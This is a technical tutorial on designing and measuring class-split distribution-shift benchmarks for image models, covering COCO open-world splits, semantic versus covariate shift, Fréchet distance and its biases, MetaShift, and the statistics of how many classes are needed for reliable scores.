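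### Random classes or whole superclasses

Two splits of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, show the effects of this choice. COCO has boxes and labels for objects from 80 classes, which are sorted into 12 broader groups such as animals and vehicles. In *open-world object detection*, a detector learns these classes in four stages. At each stage, it should recognise the classes it has learned so far and mark objects of the remaining classes as unknown.

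In the original split, by Joseph and colleagues, the first stage has the 20 classes of an older dataset, Pascal VOC, which include most of the animals and vehicles. Trucks, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes come in the second stage. Gupta and colleagues considered this a leak, because a detector that knows horses and cows has already learned much of what it needs to find a zebra. They made a stricter split in which related classes are introduced in the same stage. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *USD*, call the two versions superclass-mixed and superclass-separated.

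| Stage | Mixed split | Separated split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 20 Pascal VOC classes | Animals, people, vehicles |
| 2 | Outdoor objects, accessories, appliances, trucks and the remaining animals | Outdoor objects, accessories, appliances, furniture |
| 3 | Sports, food | Sports, food |
| 4 | Electronics, indoor and kitchen objects, furniture | Electronics, indoor and kitchen objects |

The mixed split tests whether a detector can tell a new member of a familiar group from its relatives, while the separated split tests whether it notices an object from a group it never saw in training. Which is more useful depends on what the system will encounter. A wildlife camera will mostly encounter unfamiliar animals, but a household robot may encounter almost anything.

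A held-out class related to a known class is easier to find but also easier to mislabel. In the mixed split, Gupta and colleagues' detector drew accurate boxes around zebras and giraffes but labelled them as horses.

He and colleagues call the separated split clearly more challenging, and *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) says the same for its own method, which relies on visual concepts that known and unknown classes share. The scores are less clear. These are some of the results that He and colleagues list for *unknown recall*, the percentage of unknown objects that a detector finds and marks as unknown:

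| Detector | Mixed, stage 1 | Separated, stage 1 | Mixed, stage 2 | Separated, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| PROB | 19.4 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| USD without SAM | 21.6 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 22.4 |
| USD with SAM | 36.1 | 51.1 | 34.7 | 52.1 |

SAM is a pretrained model that outlines objects of any kind. Without it, the detectors did slightly worse on the separated split at stage 1 and as well or better at stage 2. Besides how related the classes are, the splits differ at stage 1 in their unknown test objects and in the number of labelled training objects, which is about nine times as high in the separated split (421,243 against 47,223). The comparison therefore can't show how much the related classes help.

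The mixed split is also less mixed than its name suggests. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted their detector to name the broader group of an unknown object, such as "animal" for a zebra, but allowed a group as an answer only if the detector had already learned at least two of its classes. In the first three stages of the mixed split, 90% to 97% of the unknown test objects had no such group, and in the separated split none had one. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a third split that assigns the 80 classes to stages at random. In that split, 54% of the unknown objects had no such group at the first stage, 17% at the second and none at the third.

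If a builder holds out 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes at random, a held-out class will nearly always have others from its superclass in training. The chance that all four of the others are also held out is about one in a thousand. Such a split provides almost no evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of object. To test that, the builder has to hold out whole superclasses.

#### Unlabelled objects in the training images

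A photograph can contain objects of several classes, so leaving out a label doesn't remove the object. In both COCO splits, a training image of a person may also show a refrigerator that has no label yet. Joseph and colleagues point out that the detector then learns to treat the refrigerator as background. This can later lower the detector's unknown recall for a reason unrelated to novelty.

*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) avoids the problem by removing every training image that contains a held-out class. This makes the class properly unseen but shrinks the training set, especially if the class is common. Objects that the dataset never labels can still appear in the background.

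Missing labels also affect the test. COCO has no class for lamps, so a detector that correctly marks a lamp as an unknown object gets no credit, and a score that penalised false alarms would count it as a mistake. Researchers therefore use recall, although it does little to discourage a detector from drawing boxes everywhere. Detectors are usually limited to 100 boxes per image, and recall depends heavily on which 100 they keep. Zhang and colleagues found that, at stage 1 of the mixed split, their base detector located 61% of the unknown objects and marked them as unknown, but then dropped them when it selected its final boxes.

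### Semantic and covariate shift as separate axes

Wang and colleagues treat semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. For a network trained to recognise oaks from photographs but never shown a willow, a photograph of a willow is a semantic shift, and a drawing of an oak is a covariate shift.

The main argument for keeping the axes apart is that the system should respond to them in opposite ways, rejecting the willow but still calling the drawing an oak. If every new class in a test also comes in a new style, a detector can score well by detecting the style. Wang and colleagues therefore test ImageNet models separately on each axis. For semantic shift, they use classes from the larger ImageNet collection outside the usual 1,000. For covariate shift, they use images of known classes with added noise and blur, or art and other renditions of those classes.

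Kim and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. Researchers often used LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the unknown data for networks trained on CIFAR. A widely used version contains artefacts from poor resizing, which a simple measure of smoothness can detect. One detector had a published AUROC of 0.982 on this version, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. When Kim and colleagues resized the images properly and used their 40 known classes, it scored 0.518, which is close to chance. The known classes changed as well, so the artefacts may not explain the whole drop.

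If a dataset has labels for both class and style, a builder can vary each one. PACS has seven classes, each shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Advancing Open-Set Domain Generalization Using Evidential Bi-Level Hardest Domain Scheduler*, Peng, Wen and colleagues (2024) held out one class and one style at a time. A network with standard training correctly labelled 96.0% of images from known classes when photographs were the new style, but only 70.4% when sketches were. A second score, which counts only known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly, fell from 95.1 to 51.8. Some of that fall was inevitable because this score can't exceed the accuracy, but it fell much further than accuracy did, which means the change of style also made the new class harder to reject.

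The objection to the two axes is that a new class nearly always brings new visual features. A builder can move along the covariate axis alone by blurring the oaks, but can hardly move along the semantic axis alone under Wang and colleagues' formula, which keeps p(x) fixed. If a new class did satisfy the formula, no detector that sees only the images could achieve an AUROC above 0.5, so any new class that a detector can find must look different in some way.

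The objection holds for the formula, but the distinction is still useful in practice. Some of the new features belong to the class, such as a willow's hanging branches, and others only tend to come with it, such as a river in the background. A builder can reduce the second kind by choosing new classes that resemble the known ones in setting and style. ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the usual 1,000, was built with this aim. Running the detector on known classes with an altered appearance also helps. If it flags blurred oaks as often as willows, its score on willows is poor evidence that it recognises new classes.

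Holding out a whole superclass usually shifts the test set further along both axes. One CIFAR-100 superclass consists of clouds, forests, mountains, plains and seas. If all five are unknown, a detector may reject many of their images just because they have no object in the middle. If only the plains are unknown, that shortcut is much less useful, because the network has learned to accept similar pictures of clouds and seas.

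## Setting and measuring the size of the shift

The shift can be small even when the source and target have different classes. CARS196 contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and researchers usually train on the first half of its alphabetical class list and test on the second half. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) measured the shift between the two halves with the *Fréchet distance*, which is close to zero when a pretrained network produces similarly distributed features for two sets of images. The distance was 8.6 for the usual split and 2.3 for a random split with the same classes on both sides. It was 123.0 for the hardest split they built from the same cars and 235.1 for the hardest they built from a collection of product photographs.

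Splitting a car dataset alphabetically presumably puts similar saloons, vans and sports cars in both halves, because alphabetical order has little to do with what a car looks like. A builder who wants a larger or smaller shift has to set it deliberately, by choosing how much the source and target overlap, how closely related their classes are, or how far apart the classes are by some measured distance.

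### Overlap between source and target

Suppose a share *a* of the test images comes from unseen subclasses, and the rest are new images of subclasses that were in training. For a fixed classifier,

accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy on seen subclasses + a × accuracy on unseen subclasses

Su and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 scored 89.2% on the source subclasses of Living-17 and 56.8% on the target subclasses. If a quarter of the test images came from the unseen target subclasses, its accuracy would be 0.75 × 89.2 + 0.25 × 56.8 = 81.1%. The shift gap would be 8.1 points, a quarter of the full 32.4. If half did, accuracy would be 73.0% and the gap 16.2 points.

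A series of test sets with increasing overlap therefore gives no information beyond the two endpoints, provided the mix of subclasses within the seen and unseen parts stays the same. It's better to report both endpoints, so that readers who expect, say, one image in ten to come from an unseen subclass can work out the accuracy. The formula also holds for other averages over images, such as average confidence, but not for F1. AUROC doesn't depend on *a*, because it compares one new image with one known image at a time.

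Overlap in the training set is different because it changes the classifier. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs when most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. They varied the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs in training but kept the total at 1,700 images. The test set always had equal numbers of typical and untypical images. Ordinary training gave these results:

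| Untypical images in training | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (17 images) | 75.9 | 56.2 |
| 6% (102 images) | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| 12% (204 images) | 84.0 | 71.5 |

The first 85 extra images raised the worst group's accuracy by about 14 points, and the next 102 raised it by 1.4 points. If the four groups are the same size, that last gain comes from only two more test images being classified correctly. No formula based on two endpoints would have predicted this curve, so each level of training overlap needs its own trained model.

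### Choosing subclasses by hierarchy

*BREEDS* assigns subclasses to the source and target at random. In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues also tried easier assignments, where source and target subclasses share a parent in the class hierarchy, and harder ones, where they lie further apart. For the superclass "mammal", an easier split might put some dog breeds and some monkey species on each side, while a harder one might put all the dog breeds in the source and all the monkey species in the target.

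Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy on the source subclasses was about the same for every split. Accuracy on the target subclasses varied a lot and was lowest for the harder splits. After they retrained the last layer on labelled target images, target accuracy was similar for all the splits. This suggests that the choice of source subclasses caused the earlier differences, and that the target images of the harder splits were not simply harder to classify.

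CIFAR-100 has only two levels, so a builder has to add a third by hand. *Vehicles 1*, for example, divides into two-wheelers and larger vehicles. Holding out the bicycle and the motorcycle would give a harder split than holding out the motorcycle and the pickup truck, because the second split keeps a member of each group in the source. Both splits have three source and two target subclasses.

Steps in a hierarchy are a rough measure, though. In WordNet, the branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat", which reflects how finely people have named dogs more than how varied dogs look. Santurkar and colleagues moved categories up and down to even this out, but they relied on judgement. Two splits that are equally far apart in the tree may still differ in how far apart their images are.

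A builder can also keep the superclasses and draw different target subclasses. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) describes two additional target sets for Living-17, Living-17-B and Living-17-C. Networks that had learned the class hierarchy beat the comparison networks on the original target set and both additional ones. This is good evidence that their advantage didn't depend on one favourable choice of subclasses, but drawing new subclasses doesn't by itself set the size of the shift.

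### Choosing classes by measured distance

To compute the Fréchet distance, one runs both sets of images through a pretrained network and collects their features. The features of each set have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If one set has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

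Researchers mostly use this distance to compare generated images with real ones. They usually take the features from a network called Inception, hence the common name *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. Milbich and colleagues used a ResNet-50 instead. Their procedure for increasing the distance exchanges whole classes between the two sides:

1. Start from an existing split and compute the mean features of each class and of each side.
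2. For every source class, subtract its distance to the target mean from its distance to the source mean. Pick the class with the highest result, which is the one that fits the target best compared with the source.
3. Pick a target class by the same rule with the sides reversed.
4. Exchange the chosen classes and recompute the means.
5. Repeat until exchanges no longer increase the distance.

The selection rule takes little compute because it uses only the means and ignores the covariances. In an example round with one feature and invented class means, the source contains beaver, otter and bus, with a mean of 4, and the target contains seal, train and tank, with a mean of 8.

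| Class | Side | Class mean | Distance to own side | Distance to other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | source | 1 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Otter | source | 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Bus | source | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Seal | target | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Train | target | 10 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Tank | target | 11 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The procedure swaps the bus and seal classes, which changes the means to 2 and 10 and raises the squared difference between them from 16 to 64. In the next round, the same two classes rank highest again, but swapping them back would reduce the squared difference to 16, so the procedure stops.

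To increase the shift further, Milbich and colleagues removed the source classes closest to the target mean and the target classes closest to the source mean, as long as at least half the data remained. In the example, this would remove the seal and the bus, changing the means to 1.5 and 10.5 and the squared difference to 81. The network then trains on fewer images, which may lower its score for a reason unrelated to distance. In retrieval, a smaller test set can raise the score because there are fewer wrong images to confuse with the right ones.

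The swap also put all the animals in the source and all the vehicles in the target. This split is acceptable for retrieval or for detecting new classes. If the superclasses are the labels, however, it would leave the network without training examples for some labels, so exchanges must stay within a superclass. No search procedure is then necessary for CIFAR-100, because there are only ten ways to pick two target subclasses from the five in each superclass, and a builder can measure them all.

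Reversing the rule makes a split easier. Milbich and colleagues did this on CUB200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and got splits with distances of 19.2 and 28.5, compared with 52.6 for the usual split.

*Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) proposes a method that groups the classes into a training cluster and a test cluster, separated by a distance set in advance. It assigns each class to the cluster where it is more probable. Without further constraints, this sometimes left only three classes for testing, too few for the usual five-class test. A builder who optimises distance should therefore also fix the number of classes on each side.

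### How scores and rankings changed

Milbich and colleagues tested eight training methods for retrieval on eight or nine splits of each collection. Their main score was *Recall@1*, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in the test set belongs to the same class.

On the cars, the best method, S2SD, fell from 87.9% on the usual split to 72.6% on the hardest. ArcFace, the weakest, fell from 81.7% to 62.6%. The order of the methods changed little on cars and birds, but the lead of S2SD over ArcFace grew from 6.2 to 10.1 points. On the product photographs, some methods also changed places:

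| Fréchet distance | 3.4 | 24.6 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 135.5 | 155.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (%) | 79.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Multisimilarity (%) | 79.3 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 72.6 |

ArcFace was slightly better on the three easiest splits and worse on the other three. The differences were small, but larger than the variation between repeated training runs. Someone who tested only the usual split, at 3.4, would have picked ArcFace, which loses more under a larger shift.

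Performance mostly falls as the distance grows, though not as steadily as Milbich and colleagues conclude. On the birds, a larger distance did not make the test harder at the far end of the scale. S2SD scored 62.9% at a distance of 152.0 and 63.0% at 173.9, and several other methods also improved slightly.

They also summarise each method by the area under its curve of scores against distance. This single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but it hides cases where two methods' curves cross, as in the table, and it depends on the range of distances the test sets cover.

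### Problems with the Fréchet distance

The distance depends on the network that supplies the features. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two halves of one collection of tissue images using six networks. The distance was 5.9 with one network and 175.2 with another. The number of features didn't explain which networks gave larger distances.

Bhat and colleagues recommend dividing each distance by a baseline, the distance between two random halves of the reference data, with the same number of images on each side. When they compared two different collections, this reduced the spread between the six networks (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.99 to 0.42. The division removes differences of scale, but the measured size of the shift still depends on the network. It was 16 to 17 times the baseline with three of the networks and 7 to 8 times with the other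 three.

Using the ratio can also change which of two corpora seems to have the larger shift. The hardest bird split has a distance of 173.9 and the hardest car split has 123.0, but dividing these by the random-split distances (4.9 for birds and 2.3 for cars) gives ratios of about 36 and 53. Milbich and colleagues warn against comparing absolute distances between datasets. A distance is safest for ranking splits of one corpus, measured with the same network and similar numbers of images.

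#### Small samples

With unlimited images, two random halves of the same data would have a distance of zero, so the 2.3 for the cars is mostly an error from having too few images. The formula overestimates the distance on average when the means and covariances come from a sample, so this error doesn't average out. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the bias also depends on what is being evaluated, so using the same number of images every time doesn't remove it.

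Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that the bias grows in the worst case as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. This result assumes that the features are normally distributed and that one of the two distributions is known exactly. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so d² is about 4.2 million, while each half of CARS196 has about 8,000 images. In tests on ImageNet, the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high in some settings, even with 300,000 images.

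The bias hardly matters for a large shift. An error of 2.3 is about 2% of a shift of 123, but more than a quarter of a shift of 8.6. The bias matters most when a builder is checking whether a split differs from a random one at all.

The main part of the bias is proportional to 1/n, so it can be cancelled by computing the distance on a third of the images and again on the other two thirds, then taking twice the second result minus the first. Suppose the true distance is 10, the bias is 24,000/n, and each side has 6,000 images. The smaller subset, with 2,000 images per side, gives 10 + 12 = 22, and the larger one, with 4,000, gives 10 + 6 = 16. The corrected estimate is 2 × 16 − 22 = 10. Both sides of a shifted split are samples, so both have to be divided this way.

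The correction does not remove the parts of the bias that shrink faster than 1/n, and these parts can be large when there are many features and few images. A single CIFAR-100 subclass has 500 training images, far fewer than the 2,048 features. For comparisons between subclasses, using only the class means or a network with fewer features is probably wiser.

#### What the distance can miss

The formula uses only means and covariances, so sets of features with different shapes can get the same score, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out. For example, two tight clusters and one broad cloud have a distance of zero if their means and covariances match. This is a concern for class splits, where each side is a collection of clusters. The swapping rule misses even more differences, because it can't detect a split that puts the extreme classes in the source and the middle ones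 in the target if the two means are equal.

The distance also seems to level off when shifts are large. Milbich and colleagues measured it between their three collections, and all six results lay between 349 and 386, with birds about as far from cars as from household products. They suggest that the distance may have reached its limit as a measure of shift.

Milbich and colleagues repeated the swapping and removal with features from several other pretrained networks to check whether their splits were specific to one network. After they scaled each series of distances to run from 0 to 1, the series rose in much the same way. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because a procedure that picks classes to increase a distance will produce a rising series with almost any features. A stronger check would measure one fixed set of splits with every network and test whether the distances put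 the splits in the same order. This would be especially useful here because the networks they trained for retrieval also started from ImageNet-pretrained weights. Classes that are far apart in the measuring network's features may be unusually hard for a network with the same starting point.

### Keeping the test set fixed

Class swapping changes both the training and test sets at every step, so a lower score may come from harder test images rather than a larger shift. MetaShift avoids this by keeping the test images fixed and choosing training images that are increasingly distant from them.

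Liang and Zou built MetaShift from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which annotators had listed the visible objects. They grouped the images of each class by context, such as "cat with sink" and "cat with faucet", which gave them 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes. The overlap between two sets X and Y is

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

If 40 cat pictures contain a sink, 25 contain a faucet and 20 contain both, the overlap is 20/25 = 0.8. Liang and Zou linked sets with an overlap of at least 0.1, gave each set coordinates that place linked sets close together, and used the straight-line distance between two sets as the size of the shift. This measure needs no pretrained network, but it depends on which objects the annotators listed. Some images belong to several sets, so the builder has to remove any test images from the training data.

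In one experiment, the test set was 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. The training cats, on sofas and beds, stayed the same, and only the training dogs changed. The table compares ordinary training with two methods meant to cope with shift, IRM and CORAL:

| Training dogs appear with | Distance | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) | CORAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets, beds | 0.44 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
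| Bags, boxes | 0.71 | 60.5 | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| Benches, bikes | 1.12 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 48.1 |
| Boats, surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Of the methods compared, ordinary training did best at the smallest distance and worst at the largest. With 129 test images, the margin of error covers differences of a few points but not a 60-point drop.

Distance explains only part of the drop. As the training images of dogs shifted to outdoor settings, an indoor background became a sign of a cat, and the test dogs were indoors. Because the test set contained only dogs, a score of 24% means the network called most of them cats. The test set also can't detect cats mistaken for dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%. A better version would include cats and dogs both indoors and outdoors.

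A fixed test set can also be used with CIFAR-100. A builder could hold out one subclass from each superclass and use those 20 subclasses to test both an easier and a harder split. Of the four subclasses left in each superclass, the two most similar to the held-out one would be the training data for the easier split, and the other two would be the training data for the harder split. Each split would have 20,000 training images.

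### Separate levels of semantic and covariate shift

A single distance combines the effects of new kinds of object and changes of style. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to measure the two separately. They used CLIP features to compare about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, with the usual 1,000-class version.

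CLIP represents images and text with the same features, so Long and colleagues could use text to learn how to separate object from style. They wrote descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and used them to learn a transformation that puts information about the object in the first half of the features and style in the second. For every image, they measured the distance in each half to its tenth-nearest image in the 1,000-class dataset. They then sorted the images by these distances into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, which gave 64 groups.

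Of eight methods for detecting new classes, all tested with the same ResNet-50, most gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest and the highest semantic level. The simplest, which uses the network's confidence, gained about 5.6 points per level. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only 1.3 and 0.8 points per level, so they apparently react to something other than how new the object is. A test at a single level couldn't have revealed this. More covariate shift slightly lowered most methods' scores.

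The scales for semantic and covariate shift aren't fully independent. Using the style half of the features, CLIP still named the right class for 7.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.1% for guessing. New objects also often come with new styles. At the lowest level of semantic shift, 472,201 images had the lowest level of covariate shift and none had the highest. At the highest level of semantic shift, 898 images had the lowest level of covariate shift and 38,703 had the highest.

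To fill the gaps, Long and colleagues used an image generator to make 5,000 images for each of the 64 groups, in 51 styles such as papercut and stained glass. On these images, a stronger change of style made several detectors better at flagging images as new. The styles were so unusual that the detectors probably reacted to them directly. Covariate shift therefore had opposite effects at moderate and extreme levels.

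### From one level to the next

A good score at one level of shift may say little about the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten increasing levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean images and the lowest noise level, then picked the models that did best at level 4. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with spectral decoupling, a method meant to stop a network relying on only a few features:

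| Training method | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

The two methods are practically tied at level 4 but almost 22 points apart at level 6. A smaller network with ordinary training fell from 77.8% at level 4 to 47.7% at level 5.

The reverse inference, from strong shifts to milder ones, can also fail. Li and colleagues also trained networks on clean images plus strongly shifted ones. With noise, this made the networks more robust to all the milder levels. With rotated digits, adding the strongest rotations could make networks less accurate on slightly rotated digits than training on upright digits alone. With photographs altered to look poorly lit, adding the darkest level reduced accuracy even on the unaltered photographs.

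These experiments altered the images rather than holding out classes, so such sudden drops may be less common in class splits. In Milbich and colleagues' splits, the best method's accuracy on the cars fell by one to three points from each level to the next. But the rankings changed on the product photographs, so testing at one level can mislead in class splits too. It is safer to build at least three splits of the same corpus, one close to random, one in the middle and one near the largest distance the classes allow, and to report the score on each.

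## How many samples, classes and repeated splits are needed

Splits of different difficulty are comparable only if their counts match. Otherwise a larger gap may come from a smaller training set or a different mix of labels. With three source and two target subclasses in each of the 20 superclasses, CIFAR-100 gives these counts:

| Part | Subclasses | Images per subclass | Images per superclass | Total images |
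|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 500 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Source test | 60 | 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Target test | 40 | 100 | 200 | 4,000 |

The 20,000 official training images of the target subclasses are left over. A builder who needs validation images can take 50 from each source subclass, leaving 27,000 for training.

Every subclass should supply the same number of images, and every superclass should make up the same share of each part of the split, here one twentieth. Splits being compared also need the same number of training images and source subclasses. Using four source subclasses per superclass instead of three would increase the training set from 30,000 to 40,000 images, and the extra images might account for a smaller gap.

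The training set size and the number of images per subclass can't both stay fixed when the number of source subclasses varies. Going from two source subclasses to four means either doubling the training set or cutting each subclass from 500 images to 250. Su and colleagues kept the images per superclass fixed when they varied the number of subclasses. That seems the better choice, because more training data usually raises accuracy whatever the subclasses are.

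### Unequal label proportions

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of tree images and 60% of fish images right, whether or not their subclasses were in training. It has no shift gap on either label. If the source test set has four trees for every fish and the target test set has four fish for every tree, the averages are:

source accuracy = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%

target accuracy = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%

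The label proportions alone have produced a gap of 18 points.

Real superclasses can differ much more than this. In Su and colleagues' large ImageNet split, the figures were 96.0% for unseen dogs and 5.3% for unseen big cats. A test set with equal numbers of the two would average about 51%, and one with three dogs for every big cat would average 73%.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, changed the label proportions on purpose in 14 groups of datasets, including CIFAR-100 and the four *BREEDS* tasks. They drew the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how far the shares stray from the original ones, with smaller values giving more uneven shares. Under their formula, if a classifier's accuracy on each label stays the same, its average accuracy varies from draw to draw with a standard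 deviation of

(standard deviation of accuracy between labels) / √(α + 1)

If accuracy varies between labels with a standard deviation of 20 points, average accuracy moves by about 6 points at the mildest setting (α = 10) and about 16 points at the most severe (α = 0.5).

Garg and colleagues mainly studied methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled target images. These methods often beat ordinary training when label proportions stayed the same, but fell behind it when they changed severely. A two-part correction often recovered 2 to 10 points. It balances the classes during training, then multiplies the classifier's probability for each label by that label's estimated share of the target and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of trees and fish might give an image a probability of 0.6 for "tree" and 0.4 for "fish". If fish make up 80%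 of the target, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the answer changes to "fish".

The correction is useful for a system in operation. In a test of unseen subclasses, however, it makes the score also depend on how well the method estimates the proportions, so it is simpler to keep the proportions equal.

### Discarding images or reweighting them

Many corpora have classes of very different sizes, so a builder has to discard images from the large classes or give them less weight.

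For test images, reweighting is better than discarding images from the larger classes. The builder computes the accuracy of each class and averages the results, so every class counts equally. If one class has 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 100 images and an accuracy of 60%, the average is 75% either way, but its standard error is 2.5 points with all the images and 2.9 points after discarding 900 from the larger class. The difference is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller class, but keeping the images takes almost no extra effort.

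Class imbalance is harder to correct in training images. Weighting each image of the small class ten times as heavily balances the loss, but the network still has only 100 different examples of that class to learn from. If the small classes end up mostly in the target of one split and in the source of another, the two networks will have trained on different amounts of variety. Capping the number of training images per class prevents this. Discarding the extra images weakens the network, but is usually worthwhile when comparing splits. If the cap would remove most of the corpus, the builder can keep the images, reweight them, and choose splits whose source classes have similar sizes.

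Dropping the small classes altogether is tempting, but it can cost more precision than dropping images.

### Why the number of classes limits precision

An accuracy of 45% on 4,000 target images has a margin of error of ±1.5 points by the usual formula for independent images. That margin is correct for new images of the same 40 subclasses. If the 40 are meant to represent a larger population of subclasses that a system might be used on, the margin is far too small, because some subclasses are much harder than others and 40 is a small sample.

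For C classes with m test images each, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

variance ≈ σ_b² / C + σ_w² / (C × m)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of accuracy between classes and σ_w² is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer within a class. More images per class reduce only the second term.

Suppose the accuracies of the target subclasses have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 40 subclasses, the first term alone gives a standard error of 20/√40 = 3.2 points, however many images the builder adds. At an average accuracy of 45%, σ_w² is 0.45 × 0.55 − 0.20² = 0.21. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points:

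| Classes | Images per class | Total images | First term alone | Second term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4.47 | 0.72 | 4.53 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 3.16 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 40 | 600 | 24,000 | 3.16 | 0.29 | 3.18 |
| 160 | 25 | 4,000 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 1.74 |

Adding the 20,000 leftover images to the target test set makes it six times as large but lowers the standard error only from 3.24 to 3.18 points. Keeping the test set at 4,000 images but drawing them from 160 classes would nearly halve the standard error.

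Survey statisticians express the same loss as a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same class. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. In the example, ρ is 0.04/0.2475 = 0.16, so 4,000 images are as informative as about 235 independent ones, and 24,000 are as informative as about 245.

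The same problem affects text datasets. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set of 17,942 rows made by rearranging nine sentences, and argues that its effective size depends on those nine. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error of a language model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

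The problem can be especially hard to see in few-shot tests, because a tester can draw any number of tasks from the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared confidence intervals from 600 overlapping tasks with those from tasks that shared no images. On a texture dataset with 840 test images, one method scored 79.6% ± 0.5 with overlapping tasks and 84.0% ± 4.5 without overlap. Each task used 100 images, so the test set had enough images for only about eight tasks without overlap. Even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about new textures, because the same classes recur across tasks.

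#### When the first term applies

The first term is needed when the claim extends to classes outside the test. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents tested on a set of maps. Differences in difficulty between maps add uncertainty to a claim about new maps, but they cancel when two agents run on the same maps and the claim is only about those maps.

A CIFAR-100 split often lies in between. If the claim is about unseen subclasses of the same 20 superclasses, only variation between subclasses of the same superclass matters, because every split contains all 20 superclasses. Suppose that variation makes up half of the variance of 400 in the example. With 40 subclasses, the standard error from the choice of subclasses is then √(200/40) = 2.2 points. If the claim also covers new superclasses, the standard error rises to √(200/20 + 200/40) = 3.9 points, because the sample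 contains only 20 superclasses.

With two target subclasses per superclass, the standard error for fixed superclasses is easy to estimate. Let d be the difference in accuracy between the two target subclasses of a superclass. Then

standard error = √(sum of d² over the 20 superclasses) / 40

If every d were 20 points, this would give 2.2. The observed accuracies already include the noise from having only 100 images per class, so there is no need to calculate the second term separately.

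### Resampling the classes

A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the variance. It must resample classes, because resampling images would only estimate how the score varies on new images of the same classes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) likewise recommends resampling groups when test data come in groups. For 40 target classes, the steps are:

1. Compute the accuracy on each class.
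2. Draw 40 classes at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the accuracies of the drawn classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

To compare two classifiers, the builder draws one set of classes per round, scores both classifiers on it, and records the difference. For AUROC, the builder computes a separate value for each new class against the known images and uses these values in place of the accuracies. An interval for the shift gap requires resampling the source classes too.

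This version treats the 40 classes as one pool. A claim about fixed superclasses would require resampling subclasses within each superclass. With only two subclasses in each, the bootstrap would then give half the correct variance. The formula based on d avoids this problem.

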